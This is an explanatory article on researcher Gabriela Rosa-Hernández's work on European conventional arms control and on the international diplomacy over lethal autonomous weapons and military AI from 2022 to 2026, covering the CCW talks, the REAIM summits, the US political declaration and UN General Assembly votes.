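# Gabriela Iveliz Rosa-Hernández, the Arms Control Association and autonomous weapons diplomacy

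## Her career and published work

Gabriela Iveliz Rosa-Hernández is a researcher at CNA, a non-profit organisation near Washington formerly called the Center for Naval Analyses. She specialises in Russian security policy and in conventional arms control, the agreements by which states limit their non-nuclear forces and inform each other about them. Before joining CNA, she was a research associate at the Arms Control Association, a US non-governmental organisation, from April 2022 through September 2023, and reported for its journal, Arms Control Today. Her time there overlapped with international talks on autonomous weapons, which several of her colleagues covered.

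She earned a bachelor's degree in sociology at the University of Puerto Rico, then an international master's in Central and East European, Russian and Eurasian studies at the University of Glasgow. According to her Arms Control Association staff biography, *Gabriela Iveliz Rosa Hernández*, she had previously been a research fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia, and a research intern at the International Crisis Group and the Baltic Defence College. She had also contributed to research on Russia's security policy for the US Department of Defense. She speaks English, Russian and Spanish, and has lived and studied in Russia and several neighbouring countries.

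Rosa-Hernández has moved from the Arms Control Association to CNA, but many web pages still describe her as a researcher at the association, including profiles at the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and an older one at the association itself. Just Security's *Gabriela Iveliz Rosa Hernández*, an author page at an online journal of law and security, lists her as an associate research analyst in CNA's Russia Studies Program. CNA (2025) used the same title when she appeared on its podcast that October. The newest biography, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Gabriela I. Rosa-Hernandez*, adds a non-resident fellowship at the institute and describes recent work at CNA on Russian strategic deterrence, battlefield medicine and military thought. It gives no CNA job title, so her rank there may have changed since October 2025.

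Her surname appears with and without the hyphen and the accent, and "Iveliz" is missing from some bylines, so it helps to search for her articles under each version of her name.

### The association and its bylines

The Arms Control Association is a nonpartisan membership organisation that promotes public support for arms control. It publishes a monthly journal, Arms Control Today, with news reports, interviews and book reviews, and issues statements and submissions in its own name. These differ as evidence of what an author thinks. A news report shows which events a reporter followed and whom she interviewed, but most of the opinions in it belong to the people she quotes. In a signed analysis, the author argues her own case. An institutional statement gives the organisation's position, which an individual employee may not share. Readers also cannot assume that the association shares an author's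 opinions, because Arms Control Today (2022) carries a notice that opinions in the journal are solely the authors'.

Searches under both spellings of her surname found no article by her on autonomous weapons, military AI or other emerging technology, though the searches may have missed some. The association published work by other people on these subjects while she worked there. Daryl Kimball, its executive director, wrote *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) for the November 2022 issue of the journal, which also contains Rosa-Hernández's report on NATO's enlargement. Shannon Bugos, then a senior policy analyst, wrote the association's long report on emerging military technologies, *Arms Control Tomorrow* (2023), and took responsibility for its content.

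Two of the Arms Control Association's institutional statements are also not evidence of Rosa-Hernández's opinion. The association criticised a US proposal on military AI in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), a press release of 16 February that listed Bugos and the senior visiting fellow Michael Klare as contacts. It sent the United Nations its *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) in May of that year, about eight months after Rosa-Hernández had left.

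### Her reporting on European security

Her own reports for the journal mostly covered the consequences of Russia's war on Ukraine. *Finland, Sweden Apply to Join NATO* (2022), in the June issue, covered the two countries' applications of 18 May and their break with long-standing military neutrality. In November, *Finland, Sweden, Ukraine Face Hurdles Joining NATO* (2022) reported on the obstacles to membership and on Ukraine's request for fast-track membership after Russia annexed four Ukrainian regions. That autumn, Newsweek quoted her in an article questioning whether a US pledge of air defences for Ukraine was realistic, according to the Arms Control Association's newsletter.

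The reports closest to her research interests concern the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990. The treaty set equal limits on each alliance's tanks, armoured combat vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, so that neither could mass forces for a surprise offensive. Inspectors could check the numbers on site, and the parties destroyed more than 72,000 pieces of equipment.

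In *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (June 2023), she traced how the treaty broke down. The Warsaw Pact dissolved, NATO grew, and the treaty had no provision for new members. In 1999 the parties agreed on an adapted version, but the United States and its allies would not ratify it while Russian forces remained in Moldova and Georgia. Russia replied that ratification should not depend on withdrawing those forces, and in 2007 it suspended its participation. In 2011 the United States stopped carrying out certain obligations towards Russia but kept them towards the other parties. So little changed on the ground when President Vladimir Putin signed a decree in May 2023 ending Russian participation, a senior State Department official told her.

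Her report quotes Alexander Graef, a researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, who argued that the treaty's remaining value lay in its inspections and information exchanges rather than its ceilings. She pursued the question of what the treaty was still worth in *Allies Ponder the Future of the CFE Treaty* (2023), in the September issue. A senior European official, speaking anonymously, told her that the treaty no longer matched geopolitical reality, and pointed to the sublimits that still bound NATO members as they rearmed. Graef thought the limits were less of a constraint, because the ceilings were still far above the equipment that countries in the region had, with Poland the only possible future exception. Ending the treaty would also deprive its members of verifiable insight into the forces of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Moldova.

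She spoke to more than a dozen European officials on background that summer, and all of them supported rethinking the arms control instruments administered by the 57-state Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) once a new European order had emerged. Her reporting is useful, but readers cannot check anonymous officials' accounts. Russia's withdrawal took effect soon afterwards, on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary, as Graef recounts in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*.

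### Her case for military transparency

Rosa-Hernández makes her own arguments in two longer pieces, both about how Russia's war on Ukraine affected Europe's arms control agreements. According to her CNA profile, *Gabriela Rosa Hernandez*, she studied the erosion of conventional arms control in Europe and the "signaling benefits of military transparency" while at the association.

On 24 March 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published her article *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*. The Vienna Document, an OSCE agreement dating from 1990, is politically but not legally binding. Participants tell each other about their forces, defence budgets and larger exercises, and accept inspections, so that nobody mistakes an exercise for an attack. On 6 March 2023 Russia confirmed that it would not supply its data for the year.

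She thinks Moscow was returning to deliberate ambiguity, possibly because it doubted that its weakened conventional forces could still deter anyone. Secrecy might hide that weakness, but it would also make other governments more likely to misjudge what Russian forces were doing, and they would have to spend more on intelligence to replace what Russia had once told them. Her inference about Russian insecurity is plausible, and she hedges it. She also quotes Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, who objected that without trust, verification becomes a source of intelligence for the other side.

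She acknowledges that the Vienna Document had not been working well. NATO members had long complained that Russia split large exercises into smaller ones to stay under the document's 13,000-troop limit, or called them "snap" tests of readiness that needed no notice. The document also did not stop the invasion of Ukraine. She argues only that it gave governments a formal way to ask questions, and that Russia's refusals to answer were themselves informative. In spring 2021 Ukraine used the document to demand an explanation of the Russian build-up near its border. Russia said it owed none, though it accepted a Swiss inspection of the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. In early 2022 it turned down a Latvian inspection, citing Covid-19, and then stopped hosting visits altogether.

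After Russia's retreat, Western governments could either keep sharing data with Russia and get none in return, or stop and help end the agreement. She noted that even if Russia left completely, Belarus could still pass it the data.

She discusses this dilemma most fully in *Whither Conventional Arms Control in Europe?*, a chapter in *OSCE Insights 2023*, edited by Friesendorf and Kartsonaki (2024). She states there that the opinions are hers alone, and thanks the Arms Control Association for support in the early drafting and Graef for the discussions behind the chapter. She also cites *The CFE Treaty's Demise and the OSCE*, an article she and Graef wrote for Just Security in December 2023.

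The chapter is about a conflict between transparency and deterrence. A state that discloses where its forces are reassures its neighbours, but it also gives an enemy useful information and limits its own freedom to move troops. Before 2022 NATO members accepted this trade-off, and they kept observing the CFE Treaty towards each other and Belarus after Russia had stopped. The trade-off looked much worse once Belarus had helped Russia invade Ukraine, and because the treaty was legally binding, its members had to either fulfil their obligations or suspend them. Suspension let them deploy forces more flexibly, for instance in Romania and Bulgaria, and stop sharing details of those deployments with countries close to Russia.

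She writes that the Vienna Document probably survived partly because it was weaker. States could apply it selectively without legal consequences, though this may have bred resentment. Her best evidence comes from the weeks before the invasion. Belarus announced that nearly all of its armed forces would take part in a joint exercise with Russia, and Lithuania invoked the document to ask why. Belarus replied that this was a snap exercise below the thresholds. Lithuania then requested a meeting, which Poland, as chair of the OSCE, convened on 14 February 2022. Belarus avoided clear answers and Russia stayed away, as it did again when Ukraine called another session four days later.

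The episode supports her point that the document helped governments publicly expose a deception. It is weaker evidence that such tools reduce the risk of war, since Russia refused to explain itself, with few apparent consequences, and invaded anyway. She accepts much of this, judging new legally binding agreements "highly unlikely" and expecting Europe's order to rest on defence and deterrence for the foreseeable future.

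Her recommendations are accordingly modest. Moldova and Georgia could use the Vienna Document to invite foreign observers when someone spreads false claims about military activity on their territory. States could name contacts for dangerous incidents. She also argues for what she calls soft arms control tools, meaning that governments publish evidence, correct false alarms and say plainly when an incident was not an attack. For example, after a Russian fighter struck the propeller of a US drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, the US government declassified the footage. When a Russian pilot tried to shoot down a British surveillance aircraft in 2022, believing he had permission, the British government accepted that Russia had not meant to escalate.

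These are good examples of crisis management, but it is doubtful that they amount to arms control, because releasing a video doesn't restrict any government's weapons. Romania is also an odd case for her to cite, because its officials at first denied that debris from a Russian drone had landed on their territory in September 2023. Still, states can act on her proposal during a war and without Russian consent. She tentatively goes further, suggesting that Russia and the West might hold talks confined to military incidents.

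The Arms Control Association lists an article of 20 December 2022 under her name in Trust & Verify, the journal of the London-based verification organisation VERTIC. Its title suggests that it covers how the United States can arm Ukraine while limiting the risks of escalation and diversion (weapons reaching people the supplier did not intend them for). In the October 2025 CNA podcast, she discussed how the war had reinforced Moscow's existing perceptions of threat instead of changing them. This description comes from CNA's summary of the episode, so it indicates the subject of her recent work more than her own wording.

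### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva forum

Her colleagues covered diplomacy on a different class of weapon, conducted through different institutions. An autonomous weapons system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, and Bugos both define them in much the same way. In UN talks, these weapons are called lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs notes that states have not agreed on a common definition.

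The lack of an agreed definition is a practical problem. The UN office counts landmines among weapons with autonomous functions, since a mine goes off without anyone deciding to fire it. Missile defences and sentry systems can also detect and engage targets by themselves. Some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area carrying a warhead, find their targets with automated sensors, while others wait for an operator to choose a target. A broad definition would therefore cover weapons that armies have owned for decades, and a very narrow one might cover almost no weapons in service.

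An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence because it can follow preset rules, although AI can let it adjust to changing circumstances. Software that highlights objects on a screen for a human operator is military AI, but it does not make the weapon autonomous if the operator still chooses what to attack.

States have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. The subject reached the UN as a human rights issue in 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial executions, recommended an immediate moratorium on what he called "lethal autonomous robotics". In the Carnegie Council's *Sistemas de armas autónomas letales*, a former UN disarmament chief recalls urging governments to move the matter to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles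 disarmament. Sixteen countries there supported taking it up under the CCW. The convention suited the purpose because it is a framework treaty with five protocols, and its members can add another without starting over.

Since 2017 the discussions have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group). Despite its name, it is a meeting of governments, open to every state that has joined the CCW. It works by consensus, adopting a text only if no state objects, so a proposal can fail even when nearly every state supports it. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a plan to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest failed this way because a handful of states opposed it. Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that the forum could not make meaningful progress and that negotiations should move elsewhere. Defenders of consensus usually argue that it keeps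 the major military powers in the talks, and that a treaty without them would leave many of these weapons unregulated.

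## The talks on autonomous weapons from April 2022 to September 2023

The expert group, which works by consensus, met in Geneva on 25–29 July 2022, its first session after Rosa-Hernández joined the association. States had submitted ten written proposals. Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, sorts them by whether their sponsors thought international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, was sufficient. This law requires armies to attack only military targets (distinction), avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage expected (proportionality), and take feasible steps to spare civilians (precautions). Britain, Russia and a US-led group of six thought it was sufficient and proposed voluntary measures to help armies comply with it. The sponsors of the other seven proposals wanted new limits, and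 in five of these they called for a treaty.

Most states could accept the two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Even the United States acknowledged that its own proposal might be compatible with it. The two sides disagreed about whether the prohibition should restate existing law or add to it, and whether the result should be legally binding.

The chair, Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, tried to set out the points of agreement in a draft report. It covered limits on how states design and use these weapons, the human involvement that humanitarian law requires, and the responsibility of states for wrongful acts. Russia and Cuba, and to some extent India, criticised most of it and spent much of their speaking time on formalities. In March, a few weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia had already disrupted that month's session by calling for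 a postponement because sanctions kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva.

Delegates cut most of the draft to reach agreement in July. The text they adopted, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), lists the options that states had raised, from a treaty to no further legal measures. Delegates kept the point about state responsibility and a reminder that the people who plan attacks must obey humanitarian law. The group recommended that it "intensify" its consideration of proposals in 2023.

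### The 70-state statement

On 21 October 2022 the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt read a statement on behalf of 70 states to the General Assembly's First Committee in New York. The group included the United States, Britain and France, but not Russia, China, India or Israel.

The American signature attracted attention because the United States had long opposed new binding rules, but the wording made it fairly easy to sign. The 70 states' *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) described an urgent need for "appropriate rules and measures", with examples ranging from principles and good practices to limitations and constraints. Governments could endorse that whether they wanted a code of conduct or a treaty. The signatories agreed that humans must exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement", but acknowledged that states might understand such terms differently.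 The firmest passages named the two-tier approach as a point of convergence and mentioned "internationally agreed rules and limits".

In his Arms Control Today article on the statement, Kimball took it as a sign of growing support for action. (He gives the date as both 21 and 22 October, but the statement itself is dated the 21st.) He also reported that Britain, France and the United States used their national speeches to back the expert group in Geneva. This suggests that the United States had accepted the need for some kind of rules but had not changed its mind about a treaty or about where to discuss one. Its actions the following February support this reading.

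### The Hague summit and the US declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15–16 February 2023. It covered much more than weapons, including logistics, maintenance, personnel management and command. According to Boulanin, in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, 80 governments took part, and 57 of them endorsed a "call to action". China was among the 57, according to the American Society of International Law in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it, and the hosts had not invited Russia.

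The endorsing governments promised to continue the discussion and invited each other to write national strategies on military AI. The Dutch government also announced a global commission to work out definitions and conditions for responsible use. The count of 57 endorsers somewhat overstates support for the document. Boulanin, who attended, reports complaints that a small group of mainly Western states had drafted the call and circulated it very late, and that the organisers counted governments as endorsers unless they opted out. Critics also objected that it avoided the subject of autonomous weapons.

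In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra (2023) compared the moment to 1995, when states banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had deployed them. The comparison is awkward for his own summit because the 1995 ban is a binding CCW protocol, while the summit's call to action has no legal force.

On the second day the United States presented its own text, the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The February version contained twelve practices for states to follow when they develop, deploy or use military AI. States should conduct legal reviews and keep AI within a responsible human chain of command. Senior officials should review applications where a failure would have grave consequences. Each system should have a defined purpose. Armed forces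 should test it throughout its life, train its users, reduce unintended bias and be able to switch it off if it does not behave as intended.

Das (2023) reported in *Modern Warfare* that the practices also covered nuclear weapons safety. The ten measures in the revised text of November 2023 do not include that subject. Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce the revised text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration.

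All of this is voluntary. The measures call for designs and data that defence personnel can audit, but Steene and Jenks explain in their commentary that this means a country's own personnel, and that nobody outside its defence establishment needs to see anything. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and each decides what is appropriate. The declaration doesn't prohibit any weapon, so a state that has reviewed and tested an autonomous weapon and trained its operators can deploy it and still comply.

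Bonnie Jenkins, the US undersecretary of state for arms control and international security, argued for this approach in a keynote speech. She said AI would make the use of force more accurate and so help armies protect civilians, but that states should proceed at "responsible speed" because the systems could also malfunction. Her prediction about protecting civilians depends on the software identifying the right target as well as on the strike being accurate.

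The US State Department (2023) explained why it did not want a treaty in written answers to the news site Breaking Defense that March. It said it was "not the right time" because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve, so a negotiation would probably fail. It said states should first clarify what humanitarian law already requires. Supporters of a treaty would need that work anyway, the department argued, so they could back the US proposal in Geneva as an intermediate step. The argument for clarifying the law first is serious, but it would be more persuasive if the expert group had not already spent years doing so.

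On the day of the declaration, the Arms Control Association called it a positive signal but an inadequate response. Shannon Bugos attributed the US initiative to pressure in Geneva for a binding ban. Michael Klare praised the principles as "comprehensive and commendable" but objected that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". Kimball urged governments to begin negotiations in the CCW. Klare's objection is sound but incomplete, because legally binding agreements don't guarantee compliance either, as Russia had shown when it suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007.

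### The regional route

A week after the summit, on 23–24 February, Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments at La Ribera de Belén, near San José. They adopted the Belén Communiqué, agreeing to promote the "urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023) gives the number of states as 33. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, counted 32.

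Klare (2023) described both meetings in *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*, in the April issue of Arms Control Today. He wrote that the summit in The Hague began just after the Belén conference ended, but his dates show that the summit came first. So the US declaration can't have been a reply to the communiqué, and the voluntary alternative was already public when the governments at Belén asked for a treaty.

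They had several reasons to meet outside the CCW. Its consensus rule had repeatedly stopped them in Geneva, and some of them were not members. In *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, welcomed the conference for bringing in Caribbean states that the CCW does not represent. The Geneva talks centre on humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, whereas the communiqué also drew on human rights law. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the conference that police and border guards might use such weapons too. She and her colleague Mary Wareham described the meeting in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*.

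The governments left open where to negotiate, mentioning the CCW and "other multilateral fora". Thirteen countries from outside the region observed, including Russia, the United States and the Philippines. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs said it was open to voluntary norms only to the extent that they brought a binding agreement closer, which was an answer to the US argument about intermediate steps.

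The Latin American and Caribbean governments probably found it easier to agree because they had less to give up. Docherty and Wareham name ten countries that invest heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons, and none of them is in the region. The agreement at Belén therefore showed that states these weapons might one day threaten strongly wanted a treaty, but not whether the states building them would join. The regional effort continued that year. Heads of state and government endorsed the communiqué at the Ibero-American Summit in March, and the Caribbean Community held its own conference, on the human impact of autonomous weapons, in Port of Spain on 5–6 September. The host, Trinidad and Tobago, had been open at Belén to taking the issue to other UN bodies.

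### Geneva in March and May 2023

Both camps brought their texts to the expert group on 6–10 March. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The articles prohibit designing autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause civilian harm that is invariably excessive, or to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. States may develop such weapons only if users can anticipate and control their effects as the law requires. The last article makes clear that the text creates no legal obligation.

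Austria, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, wanted much more. Klare quotes an Austrian paper that would prohibit weapons outside effective human control, and those that select people as targets in a way that violates human dignity. The US-led articles contain no such rule about targeting people. Soldiers are lawful targets, so a machine that finds and kills them without further human action could comply with the articles. Austria's approach might rule out the same machine even if it never hit a civilian. Klare thought the gap was too wide for the group to agree on a common strategy in May.

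Damico was more hopeful. In *Closing Remarks of the Chair* (2023), he noted that some delegations feared a ban would stigmatise new technology. He suggested that, instead of prohibiting a class of weapon, states could promise not to develop or use systems that humans cannot control or supervise. He then wrote another draft report for the session of 15–19 May. Fifty-two states supported it in a joint statement, and others called it the minimum, according to *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

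The table compares Damico's draft of the CCW *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) with the version states accepted. The objections come from Boulanin.

| Subject | Chair's draft | Adopted text | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which weapons | Those that, once activated, identify, select, track and attack targets without further human intervention | No description | China found it unclear; Russia wanted more discussion |
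| Prohibition | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and controlled | No use if the weapon is incapable of lawful use | Russia wanted to delete the sentence |
| Human control | Users able, where feasible, to interrupt or disable the weapon | "Control" is needed to uphold the law | US and Britain: the law does not require this |
| Reliability | Weapons predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable | Removed | US, Britain, Russia and Israel: not part of humanitarian law |
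| Accountability | Chain of command, training, ways to investigate incidents | Training only | Russia: a matter for each state; India opposed the investigations |

The Pentagon had adopted reliability and traceability as principles for its own AI in 2020, and the declaration in The Hague included testing and auditing. In Geneva, though, the United States opposed similar terms in a text about what the law requires. It was willing to promise these things as good practice but not to let other states treat them as legal requirements. Austria and Mexico replied that the purpose of the CCW was to develop the law further.

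Much of the bargaining took place in private. Stop Killer Robots reports that Damico moved the talks into an informal meeting with selected states on Thursday evening and kept that format through Friday. When campaigners and the ICRC entered the room that evening, Russia asked for them to be removed. Many states objected, but the chair ruled that the observers had to leave, and the delegates finished at about one in the morning. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) also attributes the exclusion to Russia and adds that observer states had to leave too. Both accounts come from groups that wanted a stronger result and were on the excluded side, so they are better evidence of the exclusion than of who said what in the closed meeting.

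The central conclusion was that weapons based on these technologies must not be used "if they are incapable of being used in compliance with" humanitarian law. Critics called this circular. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and the conclusion doesn't help governments decide whether a particular weapon is one of them. An annex to the US-led draft articles shows that the expert group had already agreed on nearly the same words in 2019.

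The ICRC shared the criticism, writing in *Autonomous weapons* (2023) that the prohibition added nothing to existing law and, because it covered only use, missed the chance to stop anyone developing an unlawful weapon. But it saw more value in the document as a whole, because the group had at least set out a structure of prohibitions and limits on which states could build new rules. The limits concern the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. The ICRC wanted states to make these limits specific and binding, and to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably.

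The value of those limits is doubtful. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, points to the phrase "when necessary", which lets each government decide whether it needs any limits. Article 36 suspected that Russia and the United States had conceded just enough to keep other states from leaving for another forum. That is a guess about their motives, but they did have an incentive to do so, since a complete failure would have strengthened the case for going elsewhere. In July the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

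### Voluntary rules and a treaty

The US declaration is not legally binding, and a government that ignores it risks only embarrassment. A treaty would legally bind only the states that join, and Russia, India and the United States had all resisted negotiating one. Acheson responds that most disarmament treaties began without the main military powers and still affected how states acquired and used the weapons concerned. A treaty on autonomous weapons might do the same, though software inside a drone is harder to stigmatise than a landmine, which anyone can recognise.

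The difference in what they forbid is larger. The Hague texts prohibit no weapon, and the US-led articles in Geneva mostly restate existing prohibitions. The treaty that the ICRC and the campaigners want would outlaw some weapons that are arguably legal today, above all those that select people as targets. The real disagreement is probably about what to prohibit, more than about the choice between a declaration and a treaty, because a binding text that only repeated the May 2023 conclusion would change very little.

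No one could stop the United States from publishing its declaration, because it needed only willing signatories. In the CCW, any member can block a treaty or reduce it to the few provisions every government will accept. States that negotiate elsewhere can outvote an objector or leave it out, as they did with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but the objector remains free to build the weapons. In April, Klare had already named the General Assembly as a possible venue because it decides by majority vote.

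## The General Assembly votes and the Geneva talks from October 2023 to 2026

On 5 October 2023 António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly called on governments to negotiate a treaty by 2026 that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. More than 100 countries already considered such a treaty necessary, urgent and achievable, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Austria was preparing a resolution for the General Assembly.

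### The first resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) lists 27 sponsors of the draft, including Austria, Germany, Mexico and the Philippines. They stressed an "urgent need for the international community to address the challenges and concerns" that these weapons raise, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. They asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and report the following year on humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems, and on the role of humans in the use of force.

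The resolution did not define autonomous weapons, prohibit any of them or start negotiations on a treaty. Iran cited the missing definition as one reason for abstaining. But the modest text made it easier for governments that opposed a treaty to vote yes. The United States voted yes while repeating that the time was "not right" to negotiate a binding instrument. It hoped the report would help the expert group in Geneva and warned that it would not support a parallel process.

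The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye were among those abstaining. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Rosa-Hernández had left the Arms Control Association before either vote.

The drop in yes votes between November and December came mostly from absences rather than changed positions. In December, 26 members did not vote, ten more than in November. The UN General Assembly's roll call for December shows that Madagascar and South Sudan moved from supporting to abstaining, while Niger moved from opposing to abstaining.

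Russia's delegate explained his government's vote beforehand, accusing the sponsors of trying to move the subject out of the CCW, according to the United Nations meeting record (2023). He called the expert group the "only and best forum" because all the key states developing the technology took part in it. He also thought the draft one-sided. He argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators and were useful for defence, counter-terrorism and dealing with mines. He said that existing humanitarian law fully covered the weapons, and that Russia opposed any binding instrument or moratorium.

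The last point weakens the first, because a government that opposes any treaty has an obvious reason to prefer the forum where it can veto one, whatever that forum's other merits.

The sponsors responded mainly with arguments about speed and participation. According to Stop Killer Robots, the Austrian ambassador, Schweitzer, argued before the vote that technology was advancing faster than the diplomacy and that a resolution would give the talks new impetus. Indonesia and Argentina, which both voted yes, valued the chance to hear from states outside the CCW. But Argentina also praised the expert group's work and recalled its own proposal for a new CCW protocol.

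Egypt's delegate was blunter, blaming the lack of results in Geneva on states that believed they could keep their dominance and so resisted new rules. He answered the Russian argument about accuracy by saying that even an algorithm that could determine what was legal could never determine what was ethical. This disagreement is about principle, so better target recognition would not settle it.

### What majority voting changes

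The committee adopted the text by 164 votes to five, but the same five objections would have blocked it in Geneva. All five objectors belong to the CCW, and Russia's objection alone would have prevented the expert group from adopting the text.

The comparison is imperfect because a government risks less by voting no in New York than by blocking a text in Geneva. Mali or Niger might not have wanted to hold up the expert group alone. The resolution also required little of anyone. In a separate vote on the paragraph requesting the report, no country voted against it, and even Russia only abstained. South Africa also abstained on that paragraph, citing the cost of the report and the need to respect the work in Geneva, but supported the resolution as a whole.

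The 164 votes were evidence that states wanted to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN. They were weaker evidence that states supported a treaty, and weaker still that they wanted to negotiate one outside the CCW. South Korea, for example, voted yes but objected to an "arbitrary deadline" and wanted the expert group to remain the central forum.

Other votes at the same meeting showed that objections can persist after states go ahead without the objectors. Cuba was still complaining that states had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, through a "premature vote". Egypt abstained on resolutions supporting the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, partly because states had negotiated those treaties outside the UN. The United States also abstained on both.

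### New York from 2024 to 2026

Governments and non-governmental organisations spent the first half of 2024 preparing their views for the secretary-general's report. Austria held a conference in Vienna on 29–30 April, which drew more than 1,000 participants and delegations from 144 states, according to Austria's submission. The Arms Control Association sent its submission in May. Klare (2024) reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that many of the contributors were frustrated with the expert group's lack of progress and thought it had neglected the ethical question of letting machines take human lives.

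Austria and its partners returned with a new resolution each autumn. The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Two days of informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the Geneva group's draft elements, with a view to negotiations |

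Stop Killer Robots noted in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* that the 2024 resolution brought all UN members into talks on the subject for the first time. The campaign called this a small step and was disappointed that states had not launched treaty negotiations. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who had read out the 70-state statement in 2022, told Klare he regretted that the resolution provided only two days of talks and was not more explicit about regulation. But he still wanted the expert group in Geneva to move to negotiations as soon as possible, with the General Assembly adding political pressure.

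At the consultations in May 2025, Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their call for a treaty by 2026. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that many governments also asked for one, and that most wanted a strict ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably. By then it counted more than 120 countries in favour of negotiations. Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet in New York again and to adopt a more ambitious resolution with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

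The governments chose a more cautious course that autumn. Austria introduced the draft for 22 states, including Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland. They called on the CCW to finish its elements of an instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In the adopted text, states recalled Guterres's support for a binding treaty, but also his remark that the CCW's work was moving in the right direction. The 1 December vote, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), therefore gave political backing to the Geneva talks without creating a rival negotiation.

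In 2026, 163 states backed the next resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The majority has hardly grown since 2023, though it had little room to grow. Its size has not brought the objectors closer to accepting a treaty.

### The voluntary route after The Hague

Diplomacy on military AI in general continued separately. South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, where about 60 governments endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". China attended but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not. The US declaration of 2023 had gained more than 50 endorsements by 2024.

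General Assembly resolutions on military AI are easily confused with those on autonomous weapons. Mexico and other states proposed a First Committee resolution on keeping human control over nuclear weapons systems that use AI. It passed by 115 votes to eight, with the United States and other nuclear-armed states among those against, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. A government's vote on that resolution does not show its position on a treaty about autonomous weapons. Egypt had raised a related concern in 2023, when it insisted that voluntary guidelines on military AI must not prejudice efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons.

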